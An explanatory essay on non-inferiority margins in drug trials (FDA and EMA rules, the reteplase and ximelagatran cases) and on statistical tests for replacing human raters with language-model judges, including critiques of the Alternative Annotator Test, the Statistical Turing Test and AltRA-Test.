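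Suppose a trial compares a new drug with an existing one, and 80% of patients recover on each. Both drugs may have worked, or 80% might have recovered without treatment. The trial can't show which without a placebo group. Since 1985, US regulations have therefore required companies to explain why the drugs in such a trial should count as effective, according to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Companies usually cite earlier trials in which the existing drug beat a placebo, and the margin comes from the same trials.

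### M1 and M2

The FDA defines two margins:

M1 = the whole benefit, compared with placebo, that the existing treatment should have in the new trial

M2 = the largest loss of that benefit that would be clinically acceptable

Statisticians estimate M1, the drug's benefit over placebo, by pooling earlier placebo-controlled trials. They usually take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, because an overestimate could let a useless drug pass. M2 is then a clinical judgment about how much of that benefit it would be acceptable for patients to lose. It is usually half of M1 in trials of heart drugs, and commonly 10 to 15 percentage points in antibiotic trials, where the benefit tends to be much larger.

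M2 can never be larger than M1, even if doctors would consider a larger difference unimportant. Suppose a drug saves two lives per 100 patients, and doctors think a difference of three per 100 is too small to matter. A trial that only ruled out a loss of three lives per 100 would not have ruled out a loss of two, which is the existing drug's whole benefit, so the new drug might do nothing.

Missing M1 is also more serious than missing M2. If a trial fails to rule out a loss of M1, the FDA concludes that it has not shown the drug works, just as it would for a placebo-controlled trial with a p-value above 0.05. The FDA may accept a narrow miss on M2, such as ruling out a loss of 52% of the benefit when the planned limit was 50%.

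### Reteplase and half the benefit of streptokinase

Streptokinase, the clot-dissolving drug whose early trials had looked like failures, later became the standard of comparison for newer ones. In the pooled placebo-controlled trials, it saved 2.6 lives per 100 heart attack patients, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1. The FDA used 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug must keep at least half of the benefit:

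M2 = 2.1 / 2 = 1.05 deaths per 100 patients

*Randomised, double-blind comparison of reteplase double-bolus administration with streptokinase* (Wilcox, 1995) reports a trial of 6,010 patients. After 35 days, 9.02% of patients given reteplase had died, compared with 9.53% of those given streptokinase. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.98 fewer deaths per 100 patients with reteplase to 0.96 more. The upper end was below the margin of 1.05, so reteplase met it, and the FDA approved the drug. The trial's own margin was slightly stricter, at 1 percentage point.

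Wilcox also describes the difference in deaths as non-significant. A trial half the size with the same death rates would also have found a non-significant difference, but its confidence interval would have extended to about 1.6 extra deaths per 100 patients, so it would have failed to show that reteplase was non-inferior.

*Trials demonstrate clot-busting superiority*, a news article for clinicians, reports that some of the FDA's outside advisers thought new drugs should have to keep more than half the benefit. One of them, Alastair Wood, wanted at least 75%. An FDA reviewer estimated that the data for reteplase supported about 65%, so it would have failed Wood's test. Requiring 75% would have halved the margin and, by the article's estimate, meant enrolling four or five times as many patients in the trial.

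### Ximelagatran and two conflicting margins

Warfarin, whose dose doctors have to keep adjusting, prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. Ximelagatran was a newer drug that patients could take at a fixed dose. To set a margin for it, the FDA pooled six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin published between 1989 and 1993. The rate of strokes and related events with warfarin was 0.361 times the rate with placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527. At the cautious end of that interval, a drug that did nothing would lead to 1 / 0.527 times as many events as warfarin:

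M1 = 1 / 0.527 = 1.898

M2 = √1.898 = 1.378

Taking the square root of a ratio halves it on the log scale, so M2 again keeps half of the benefit.

In SPORTIF V, a double-blind trial of 3,922 patients, the event rate with ximelagatran was 1.39 times the rate with warfarin, and the interval ran from 0.91 to 2.12. The difference was not significant (p = 0.13, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SPORTIF V* (2010)). But the interval extended beyond both of the FDA's margins, M2 and M1, so the trial had not shown that ximelagatran kept half of warfarin's benefit, or even that it worked better than a placebo.

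The trial report, *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* (2005), reaches the opposite conclusion from the same data, that ximelagatran is non-inferior to warfarin (p < 0.001). The event rates were 1.6% a year with ximelagatran and 1.2% with warfarin. The interval for the difference ran from −0.13 to 1.03 percentage points a year, and its upper end was below the trial's margin of 2.0 points.

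Whether 2 points is a strict margin depends on how many strokes people have on warfarin. The company had assumed a rate of 3.1% a year, according to Public Citizen's *Testimony on Ximelagatran (Exanta)*, a statement by a consumer advocacy group that opposed approval. The actual rate was 1.16%. Converting the FDA's ratios into percentage points shows how much this changed:

| | Assumed warfarin rate (3.1%) | Actual warfarin rate (1.16%) |
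|---|---|---|
| M2 | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| M1 | 2.8 points | 1.0 points |
| Margin in the trial | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

At the assumed rate, the trial's margin was too wide to protect half of warfarin's benefit, but meeting it would still have shown that ximelagatran had some effect. At the actual rate, the margin was nearly twice warfarin's whole benefit. The interval's upper end of 1.03 points was almost equal to M1 and far above M2. The result looks slightly better in the table than in the FDA's ratios because the table ignores uncertainty in warfarin's event rate.

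Public Citizen quotes an FDA medical reviewer who wrote that the margin "was not agreed to by the Agency" and was "too liberal". *Trials and Tribulations of Non-Inferiority* (Kaul, Diamond and Weintraub, 2005) also criticized the margin as too generous for patients who had so few strokes.

In a second trial, SPORTIF III, the event rate with ximelagatran was 0.71 times the rate with warfarin (0.48 to 1.06). SPORTIF investigators complained in a published reply, *Trials and Tribulations of Noninferiority* (2006), that their critics had neglected this trial. They had a point, since a simple weighted average of the two trials gives a ratio of 0.97 (about 0.73 to 1.30), which would satisfy even M2. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and averaging them doesn't explain why. Doctors and patients in SPORTIF III knew who was taking which drug, and the FDA's statistical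 reviewer put more trust in SPORTIF V, which was double-blind. The FDA rejected the application. Besides the problem with the margin, 6% of the patients on ximelagatran in SPORTIF V had signs of liver damage, and at least one died of liver disease.

### Did the existing treatment work this time?

A margin based on past benefit is valid only if the existing treatment works about as well in the new trial as it did in earlier ones. Regulators say a trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference of a given size between treatments. For the FDA, this means that the existing treatment would have outperformed a placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included a placebo group. Nobody can check this directly without that group, so the evidence has to come from earlier trials, how closely the new trial resembles them, and how well it was run.

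For some conditions, the earlier trials are too inconsistent to derive a margin from. Even well-run trials of effective drugs for depression, insomnia or pain often fail to show a benefit over placebo. If a new antidepressant does as well as an old one, it may be because neither worked in that trial.

In five of six placebo-controlled trials of aspirin after a heart attack, fewer people died on aspirin than on placebo, but in the sixth and largest, with 4,524 patients, 10.9% died on aspirin and 9.7% on placebo. The combined death rate with aspirin was 0.86 times the rate with placebo, but the interval ran from 0.69 to 1.08, so the FDA concluded that nobody could set an M1 for preventing deaths. Leaving out the largest trial would have produced an M1, but the agency says that a trial's disagreement with the others is not a good enough reason to exclude it.

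Even a consistent benefit can shrink as medicine changes. The constancy assumption is that the existing treatment's effect is still the same as in the earlier trials. ACE inhibitors, for example, reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the drugs of the time. Patients now also take beta blockers and spironolactone, and the FDA says it is unknown whether ACE inhibitors would still have the same effect.

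The assumption is often more plausible for ratios than for differences. If a drug prevents a quarter of deaths, it saves 20 lives per 100 patients when 80 would otherwise die, but only 5 when 20 would. Deaths after heart attacks had been falling in the streptokinase trials, so the FDA used ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs. For tenecteplase, the comparison drug was alteplase, which cut the death rate to at most 0.78 times the placebo rate. Keeping half of that 22% reduction meant a death rate of at most 0.89 times the placebo rate:

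margin = 0.89 / 0.78 = 1.14

The upper limit in the tenecteplase trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

Sometimes there are no placebo-controlled trials. For bacterial pneumonia, the FDA used hospital records from before and after the first effective drugs. In one set, 41% of untreated patients died, compared with 17% of those treated with sulfonamides. These comparisons are old and not randomized, but the benefit is so large that the agency accepts a margin of about 10 percentage points. It would not accept a 15-point margin based on historical cure rates of 40% without treatment and 55% with it, because a change in how doctors define the disease could produce that 15-point difference.

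### Why careless trials succeed

Suppose an old drug cures 80% of patients, a new one cures 70%, and 40% recover without treatment. If half of the patients in each group never take their pills, the cure rates fall to 60% and 55%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. With a margin of 8 points, a large enough trial would correctly fail the new drug if all patients took their pills but wrongly pass it if half of them didn't.

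Carelessness helps the company in a non-inferiority trial, just as tired raters helped the judge, whereas in a placebo-controlled trial it would make an effective drug look more like the placebo. The FDA lists many such problems, including enrolling the wrong patients, measuring outcomes badly and losing track of people, and says poor quality usually can't be corrected for afterwards.

Researchers normally analyse every patient as part of the group they were assigned to, even if the patient didn't take the drug. This is cautious in a placebo-controlled trial, but in a non-inferiority trial it can hide a real difference between the drugs.

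The European Medicines Agency wants companies to compare the new trial with the old ones, checking whether the existing treatment performed as it had before, whether the patients were similar, and how many broke the protocol or dropped out. If the existing treatment performed differently, the margin may no longer be appropriate, even though the company fixed it in advance. A placebo group shows much more directly whether the existing treatment worked in the new trial, but adding one is usually ethical only if a short period without treatment would do no lasting harm.

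### Combining the old and new evidence

There are two common ways to calculate whether a new drug has kept enough of the old one's benefit. The examples so far used the fixed-margin method, in which one confidence interval, from the earlier trials, sets M1 and another, from the new trial, has to exclude the margin. In the synthesis method, researchers instead add the two estimates together:

new drug vs placebo = (new drug vs old drug) + (old drug vs placebo)

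The fixed-margin method can also be written this way. The methods then differ only in the standard error:

fixed margin: standard error = SE from old trials + SE from new trial

synthesis: standard error = √(SE from old trials² + SE from new trial²)

The fixed-margin figure is always larger, so that method is more cautious. In an example from the European Medicines Agency, the old drug beats placebo by 13 points (standard error 1.53), and the new drug beats the old one by 5 (standard error 3.06). Both methods estimate that the new drug beats placebo by 18 points. The 95% interval runs from 9.0 to 27.0 with the fixed-margin method and from 11.3 to 24.7 with synthesis.

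Ximelagatran failed the FDA's test with both the synthesis and fixed-margin methods. Warfarin's estimated benefit was 1.02 on the log scale, and in SPORTIF V ximelagatran lost an estimated 0.329, or about a third of that benefit. To show that the loss was less than half, the FDA needed a test statistic below −1.96, but it got −0.79 with synthesis and −0.62 with a fixed margin. The trial had only 88 strokes and related events, too few to rule out a much larger loss.

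The FDA generally wants the fixed-margin method for M1 and accepts synthesis for M2. Synthesis needs fewer patients, but researchers can specify in advance only what fraction of the benefit to keep, so doctors can't say beforehand how many extra deaths or strokes they would accept. Both methods depend on the constancy assumption. The fixed-margin method is more cautious, which gives some protection if the old drug's effect has shrunk a little, but not if most of it has gone.

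### Losing some benefit with each new drug

If each new drug only has to keep half of the previous one's benefit, the second new drug could have a quarter of the original benefit and the third an eighth. Statisticians call this loss bio-creep. Automated judges could lose agreement with human raters in the same way if researchers validated each new judge against the previous one instead of against people.

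*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of such trials and found that bio-creep was rare unless the constancy assumption was violated. This is plausible, because a drug that is exactly as bad as the margin allows has only a 2.5% chance of passing, and three such drugs are very unlikely to pass in a row. But if the existing treatment's benefit has shrunk and nobody has reduced M1, inferior drugs pass much more easily, and each one that becomes the new standard makes the problem worse.

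Regulators can also limit the loss by restricting which drug a company compares its own with. The FDA requires a comparison drug whose effect is well established, preferably in placebo-controlled trials. If several related drugs differ considerably in effect, it suggests using the most effective one.

### The European draft

The European Medicines Agency published its *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* for comment in November 2025, to replace documents from 2000 and 2005. The guideline was still a draft in August 2026, more than two months after the consultation closed.

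The agency distinguishes absolute efficacy from relative efficacy. To show absolute efficacy, a company only has to show that its drug would have beaten a placebo. The margin then comes from past trials, and it should usually preserve a fraction of the existing drug's benefit in case the constancy assumption is wrong. To show relative efficacy, the company has to show that its drug is not unacceptably worse than the existing one, so the margin needs a clinical justification based on what the loss of benefit would mean for patients.

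Setting the margin as a fraction of the old drug's benefit is not enough to justify it. The European Medicines Agency points out that a drug's very large effect doesn't mean patients could accept a large loss of benefit. Companies should refer to earlier trials that found differences of a similar size, including differences that experts judged too small to matter. The margin should also be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still regard as effective.

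The two agencies seem to disagree about whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow a wider M2 for a drug with fewer side effects or some other advantage. The European Medicines Agency would not let a company widen its margin because of advantages it only assumes when planning the trial. The company should first show that the drug works and then demonstrate the advantage, so that regulators can weigh one against the other. Ximelagatran is a good example in favor of the European approach, because its convenience might have seemed worth a few extra strokes before anyone knew how often it harmed the liver.

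The draft also covers estimands, which are exact descriptions of the effect a trial is meant to measure, including how the analysis handles patients who stop taking a drug, switch to another or add one. These choices can hide a difference between drugs. For example, if patients on the weaker drug take more additional medicine, both groups may end up equally well. In *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)*, Mütze, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) simulated patients in weight-loss trials and found that such choices changed the estimated benefit, and therefore M1. A margin may therefore be wrong for a trial that handles these patients differently from the trials used to derive it.

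The draft also covers non-inferior safety, which the FDA's guidance leaves out. A company tries to show that its drug doesn't increase the risk of some harm by an unacceptable amount, compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. When the comparison is with a placebo, there is no earlier benefit to preserve, so nothing corresponds to M1. The European Medicines Agency says the margin should rest on clinical judgment, such as how much extra risk would be acceptable, but it doesn't propose a general figure.

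### Is M2 too subjective?

Drug companies called the definition of M2 vague and subjective when the FDA published its draft guidance in 2010, and the FDA did not provide a new one in the final version, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*. EFSPI (2025), a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, argued in comments on the draft that meeting M1 should be enough. A company that tests its drug against a placebo only has to show an effect greater than zero. EFSPI saw no reason to demand more of a company that has to compare its drug with an existing treatment, especially when the extra requirement depends on a judgment that is often poorly understood.

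The FDA replies that these trials have no placebo group because it would be unethical to deny patients the existing treatment's benefit, and that approving a drug that loses most of that benefit would be hard to defend for the same reason. The agency also cites a 1995 US government policy that new drugs for life-threatening diseases, or for dangerous contagious ones, should be as effective as those already approved.

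This is a good argument for having an M2, but it doesn't explain why M2 should be half of M1. The FDA acknowledges that 50% is common at least partly because keeping more of the benefit would require impractically large trials. It has also been flexible about the figure. Two trials of Xeloda, a drug for colorectal cancer, were meant to show that it lost no more than half of the older treatment's survival benefit. One trial ruled out a loss of more than 39%, but the other could only rule out a loss of more than 90%. The agency relaxed the criterion because there were two trials, and it found further support in Xeloda's higher tumour response rates and close chemical similarity to the older drug.

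A fixed fraction can also be too strict. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) points out that when the existing treatment is highly effective, a new one may be valuable even if it fails to preserve the required share of the benefit. If a drug prevents 90% of infections, keeping half of that benefit on the log scale means preventing at least 68%. A new drug that prevented 60% would fail, although it could help people who can't take the old one. The European Medicines Agency worries instead that half of a large benefit is too much to lose.

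Both concerns are reasonable, and no single percentage can address both. Doctors and regulators still have to decide what loss they would accept in deaths, strokes or infections. For reteplase, keeping half of streptokinase's benefit meant accepting up to about one extra death per 100 patients. Stating the margin in deaths makes it much clearer what the FDA was agreeing to.

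## Statistical tests for replacing human raters with a language model

Researchers have designed three tests of whether a language model can replace a human rater. Each allows the model to fall slightly short of people, or to differ slightly from them, so each needs a margin. The FDA could state its margin for reteplase as extra deaths per 100 patients, but the designers of these tests had no such figure and based their margins on what raters cost, how much two groups of raters differ, or simulations.

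### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues published the Alternative Annotator Test in January 2025. They recommend having at least three people label the same items. Researchers leave out one rater, then compare both that rater and the judge with the people who remain. On each item, they calculate what share of the remaining raters chose the same label as the rater, and what share chose the same label as the judge. The higher share wins the item, and equal shares are a tie. For numerical scores, whichever score is closer to the remaining ones wins. The results give two "advantage probabilities":

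judge's advantage = share of items that the judge wins or ties

rater's advantage = share of items that the rater wins or ties

The null hypothesis is that the judge falls short by at least the margin:

judge's advantage ≤ rater's advantage − margin

Ties count for both sides, so the difference between the two probabilities is the share of items the rater wins outright minus the share the judge wins outright. With a margin of 0.2, the judge can lose up to 20 more items per 100 than it wins.

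Suppose that out of 100 items the rater wins 16, the judge wins 14 and the other 70 are ties. The rater's advantage is 0.86 and the judge's is 0.84. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.055, so the test statistic is:

t = (0.02 − margin) / 0.055

Calderon and colleagues recommend a different margin for each kind of rater, and the choice decides the result:

| Raters | Margin | t | p-value |
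|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | −1.45 | 0.07 |
| Skilled raters, such as trained students | 0.15 | −2.36 | 0.01 |
| Experts | 0.20 | −3.27 | 0.0007 |

Researchers repeat this for every rater. Because each comparison adds another chance of a false win, they apply a correction that keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at or below 5%. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. With three raters, it has to beat two, which usually requires the two lowest p-values to both be below about 0.018.

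Calderon and colleagues describe a win as a significant advantage for the model once researchers account for its lower cost. But a non-inferiority test allows a judge to pass even if it does slightly worse than the rater, as the judge in the example did when it easily passed with the margin for an expert.

Counting how many individual raters the model beats prevents one bad rater from deciding the outcome. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam when three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

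### Results on MT-Bench and SummEval

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. But when the models received instructions without examples, they all failed on MT-Bench and on SummEval, a collection of scored news summaries, with winning rates of zero even at the loosest margin.

GPT-4o's failure to pass the test on MT-Bench is striking because Zheng and colleagues had used that benchmark in 2023 to argue that a strong model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the comparisons, and two raters agreed with each other on 66%, which would have been enough for the 2023 argument. But each rater had labelled about 82 comparisons, and most comparisons had only two raters, so leaving one out left a single person to compare with. The failed test therefore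 doesn't show that GPT-4o was a worse rater than people, but the two percentages don't show that it was as good either.

In SummEval, three experts scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For factual consistency, 89% of the majority scores were 5, while most of the models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Adding four scored examples to the prompt brought the models' scores closer to the experts'. With these examples, in repeated samples of 100 items, GPT-4o mini won against 77% of the raters on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro against 59%, so both passed. The models may have been capable of the task all along and only needed examples of how generously the experts scored.

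These models are now old, and newer ones do better, but how much better depends on how many judges researchers try. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports 5,787 trials of the test, each pairing a judge (a model and a prompt) with one of 103 criteria for scoring students' answers in economics and medicine, or about 56 trials per criterion. The judge passed in 42% of the trials. The paper also reports that a model could grade 87% of the criteria, because at least one judge passed on each of those. The test corrects for the number of raters but not for the number of judges, so some of the judges that passed probably did so by chance. Researchers who try many judges should choose one using some of the items and test it on the rest.

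### When one label is common

When most items deserve the same label, ties can let a useless judge beat a human rater. Suppose the remaining raters unanimously call 90 outputs harmless and 10 harmful. The left-out rater flags 8 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 3 of the harmless ones. Against this rater, a judge that never flags anything loses on 8 items, wins on 3 and ties on 89. The rater leads by only 5 items in 100, or 0.05, so the judge easily beats the rater once a margin of 0.2 is applied.

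Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the flaw, noting that a model that always answered 5 would pass on SummEval's consistency scores. In their experiments, Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' across SummEval, but it passed on consistency because it also gave mostly 5s.

Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. In the example, a harmful item gets a weight of 1 / 0.10, or 10, and a harmless one gets 1 / 0.90, or 1.11:

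weighted difference = (8 × 10 − 3 × 1.11) / (10 × 10 + 90 × 1.11) = 0.38

The judge now fails with any of the recommended margins. After weighting, these 100 items provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. But harmful outputs are usually rare, so anyone who uses this test on a safety grader should still apply the weights.

### A margin based on labour costs

Calderon and colleagues recommend the largest margins for experts, mainly because expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a model that replaces experts saves more. They also argue that experts are more reliable and therefore harder to match. When raters agree poorly, they recommend a smaller margin.

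They chose the range partly by checking which margins separated the models. With margins above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset, and below 0.05 almost every model failed. This is a sensible way to find a test that distinguishes between models, but it doesn't show how many errors the users of the labels can tolerate.

People tend to hire experts when mistakes are serious, so basing the margin on cost allows the most error on the tasks where it matters most. Among the ten datasets, the judge could fall short by 0.2 when replacing experts who assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, but by only 0.1 when replacing crowd workers who read restaurant reviews. Drug regulators instead set tighter limits for drugs such as warfarin, because small differences can hurt patients.

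The choice of margin mattered for the teenagers' data. With a margin of 0.2, GPT-4o won against three of the four experts. With 0.1, the best model didn't pass at any of the sample sizes that Calderon and colleagues tried. Results also differed widely between the ten questions the experts answered about each response, which the overall result doesn't show. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four other questions, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

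Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, and the possible justifications they list include the consequences of mistakes. They also suggest requiring the model to win against more than half of the raters when the stakes are high. For a safety grader, the consequences of mistakes should be the main justification for the margin. Cheap labels may still be worth some loss of quality, but researchers can weigh that separately, as the European Medicines Agency wants companies to do with a drug's other advantages.

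### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* proposes a test of whether a model can join a group of raters without noticeably changing how well they agree. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* calls it a Statistical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. The steps are:

1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of human raters.
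2. Replace one rater's labels with the model's, recalculate alpha, and do the same for each of the other raters in turn.
3. Repeat both calculations on many bootstrap samples of the items.
4. Use TOST to test whether the average alpha with the model lies within a margin of the average alpha without it.

The margin comes from a second group of people who labelled the same items:

margin = (alpha of first group − alpha of second group) × fraction

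The researchers choose the fraction. They tested GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each of two datasets, and these were the average results of ten runs:

| | MovieLens (film ratings) | PolitiFact (truth of political claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in each group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
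| p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The paper concludes that GPT-4o mini was indistinguishable from a person at rating films but not at checking facts, and attributes the difference to the knowledge and judgment that fact-checking requires. The table doesn't support this explanation very well, because on PolitiFact GPT-4o mini changed alpha by only 0.002, and random labels came closer to passing the test than it did.

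An unstable margin probably explains the odd result. Two groups drawn from the same population should differ in alpha only by chance, so the margin depends partly on chance. On PolitiFact, its standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.030, almost as large as its average. In some runs the margin was probably close to zero, so hardly any judge could have passed. Labeling more items would make this worse, because the chance difference between the groups would shrink, and so would the margin.

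Large groups cause a different problem, because replacing one rater among 43 barely affects alpha, no matter what replaces that rater. Random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008 on PolitiFact, which is well within the average margin.

### A standard error that depends on computing time

The test also calculates its standard error incorrectly:

standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here s is the standard deviation of the bootstrapped alphas, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of alphas in the two sets. Since s already estimates how much alpha would vary from one sample of items to another, dividing it by the square root of the number of bootstrap draws wrongly treats each draw as new data.

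If s is 0.05 and each set contains 300 alphas, the formula gives a standard error of 0.004. Increasing each set to 30,000 alphas would reduce it to 0.0004 without any new human labels. With enough draws, any judge whose average alpha fell within the margin would pass, however uncertain that average was. The MovieLens p-values tended to fall as the number of draws rose from 50 to 500, which the paper interprets as greater stability. In a valid bootstrap, extra draws make the p-value more precise but don't push it steadily towards zero.

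The formula also has an error in the opposite direction, because it assumes independence between two alphas that come from the same items and tend to rise and fall together. The p-value of 0.004 could therefore be too low or too high. The simplest correction is to calculate the difference between the two alphas in each draw and check whether the 5th and 95th percentiles of those differences lie within the margin.

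The recommended minimum of 80 items is also doubtful. The formula behind it needs a z-value, but the paper seems to use the confidence level, 0.95, instead. With the z-value for one-sided 95% confidence, 1.645, the formula gives about 240 items.

### AltRA-Test

Both tests compare the model with identifiable people who have each labelled many of the same items, but in many projects each person labels only a few. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people rate only ten pairs each, which left the Alternative Annotator Test with too little power to be useful, so it reported the judge's average advantage probability instead. That figure is a reasonable description of the data, but it counts every tie in the judge's favour and involves no margin, so it can't justify replacing the raters.

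Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, for such cases. Calderon, Reichart and Dror, who created the Alternative Annotator Test, are among its designers. The test needs at least three human labels for each item but no information about who gave them:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of items.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a mixed panel by replacing one of the three labels with the judge's.
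4. Calculate alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
5. Calculate the margin and add it to the change in alpha.

After 300 or so repetitions, the judge passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero. This percentile depends on the number of items, and extra draws don't shrink the uncertainty. The null hypothesis and margin are:

mixed alpha + margin ≤ human alpha

margin = 0.1 × (3 / k) × (1 − human alpha)

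Here k is the number of labels in each panel. If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04 for panels of three and 0.012 for panels of ten. The adjustment solves the problem of large panels because the margin shrinks along with the effect of replacing one label.

The margin lets the mixed panel disagree up to 10% more than the human panel. Because one of the three pairs in a mixed panel is still a pair of people, a judge that uses each label about as often as people do can disagree with a person up to 15% more often than two people disagree with each other. For example, if two people disagree on 20% of items, the judge can disagree with each of them on up to 23%.

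### Simulations and real data

Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy, so Omar and colleagues simulated raters and judges whose true error rates they knew. With four possible labels and 200 items, judges more accurate than people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones about 1%. With 100 items, the more accurate judges passed 88% of the time. The less accurate judges passed most often, in 8% of runs, when they were only slightly worse than very unreliable people, because any margin allows a judge to be slightly worse and still pass.

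When the tests wrongly accepted judges at the same rate, AltRA-Test accepted more good judges than either of the other tests, and its lead was largest with few items. When human raters tended to make the same mistake and the judge didn't, the Alternative Annotator Test passed 18% of the less accurate judges, compared with 2% for AltRA-Test. However, all items were equally hard in these simulations, whereas real people and models often struggle with the same items.

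Two-label tasks were harder to test. With 200 items, only 82% of the more accurate judges passed. Most safety graders choose between two labels, harmful and harmless, so the generally recommended sample of about 100 items is probably too small for them.

Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. With a standard prompt that told the models to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each judge raised this to 95 (47%), though some of the increase may again be luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed when predicting restaurant ratings from reviews, and none passed when rating the severity of hate speech, the intensity of loneliness or the persuasiveness of arguments.

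These failures can reflect a large drop in agreement or too few items. On loneliness, even the best judge lowered alpha from 0.90 among people to 0.69. On hate speech, the best judge lowered it from 0.53 to 0.51, which was within the margin of about 0.05. But the 300 items were too few to rule out a larger loss, so that result is inconclusive.

Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110. The advice to use about 100 items comes from this result, but the result describes judges already known to pass, many of which raised agreement. A judge that is only just good enough would need more items.

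One dataset consisted of images with known correct labels, so the test could be checked directly. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can work on real data, at least on a task that people find easy.

### Why the equivalence version rejects better judges

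The equivalence version of Omar and colleagues' test also fails a judge that raises agreement by more than the margin. In the simulations, this cut the pass rate from 98% to 3% for judges that were more accurate than people.

Accurate judges raise agreement. Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time and rarely make the same mistake. They agree on about 64% of items, but a judge that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%. Replacing either person with that judge makes the panel more consistent, but the equivalence version of the test counts this improvement as a difference from people.

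The equivalence version, meant for studies of human disagreement, also needs far more data. With a slightly wider margin of 12.5% of human disagreement, a judge exactly as accurate as people passed 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

### When people barely agree

AltRA-Test's margin widens as agreement among the human raters falls, much as regulators widen the limits for highly variable drugs. When agreement is low enough, even a judge that guesses at random can pass. In simulations with 200 items, a random judge never passed when the human raters' alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05.

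The rules for drug trials help to explain this. M2, the acceptable loss, must never exceed M1, the existing drug's whole benefit. Here the equivalent of M1 is the loss of agreement from replacing a person with a judge that guesses at random. If the random judge uses each label as often as people do, only one of the three pairs in the panel still agrees more than chance would predict, so alpha falls by two thirds:

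| Human alpha | Loss from a random judge | Margin | Share of a rater's contribution the judge must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.090 | None |
| 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.080 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 0.267 | 0.060 | 78% |
| 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.040 | 90% |

The two figures are equal when human alpha is about 0.13. Below that, a random judge will pass if the study has enough items, so the simulations would have produced more false passes between 0.1 and 0.13 with a larger sample. Omar and colleagues propose a minimum alpha of 0.2, which excludes random judges but still allows a judge to lose more than half of what a person contributes.

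Five of the 20 datasets fall below this limit. Omar and colleagues include them for completeness, but they inflate the number of passes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful judge, passed on 16 datasets, including all five of these.

### Safety ratings from different groups of people

The most relevant data for safety graders come from DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations with chatbots. The same 123 people rated the safety of every conversation, so Omar and colleagues could run all three tests on it, along with a non-inferiority version of the Statistical Turing Test:

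| Test | Margin | Models that passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test | 0.1 | 9 |
| AltRA-Test | 10% of human disagreement | 4 |
| Statistical Turing Test, non-inferiority version | Half the difference between two human groups | 3 |
| Statistical Turing Test | Half the difference between two human groups | 2 |

A researcher could therefore report that most of these models can replace human safety raters, or that few can, depending on the test used. Gemini 3.7 Flash won against 81% of the raters in the Alternative Annotator Test, but including it in a panel lowered the panel's alpha from 0.20 to 0.10 or less. The results can differ because a model gets many ties in the Alternative Annotator Test by giving the most common label, while alpha largely discounts agreement that chance would produce. Across nine datasets, the Alternative Annotator Test and AltRA-Test led to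 the same conclusion in 68 of 94 cases.

The four models that passed AltRA-Test were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. The human alpha was 0.20, at the edge of the range in which Omar and colleagues recommend the test, and the models had to keep only about 40% of a rater's contribution to pass.

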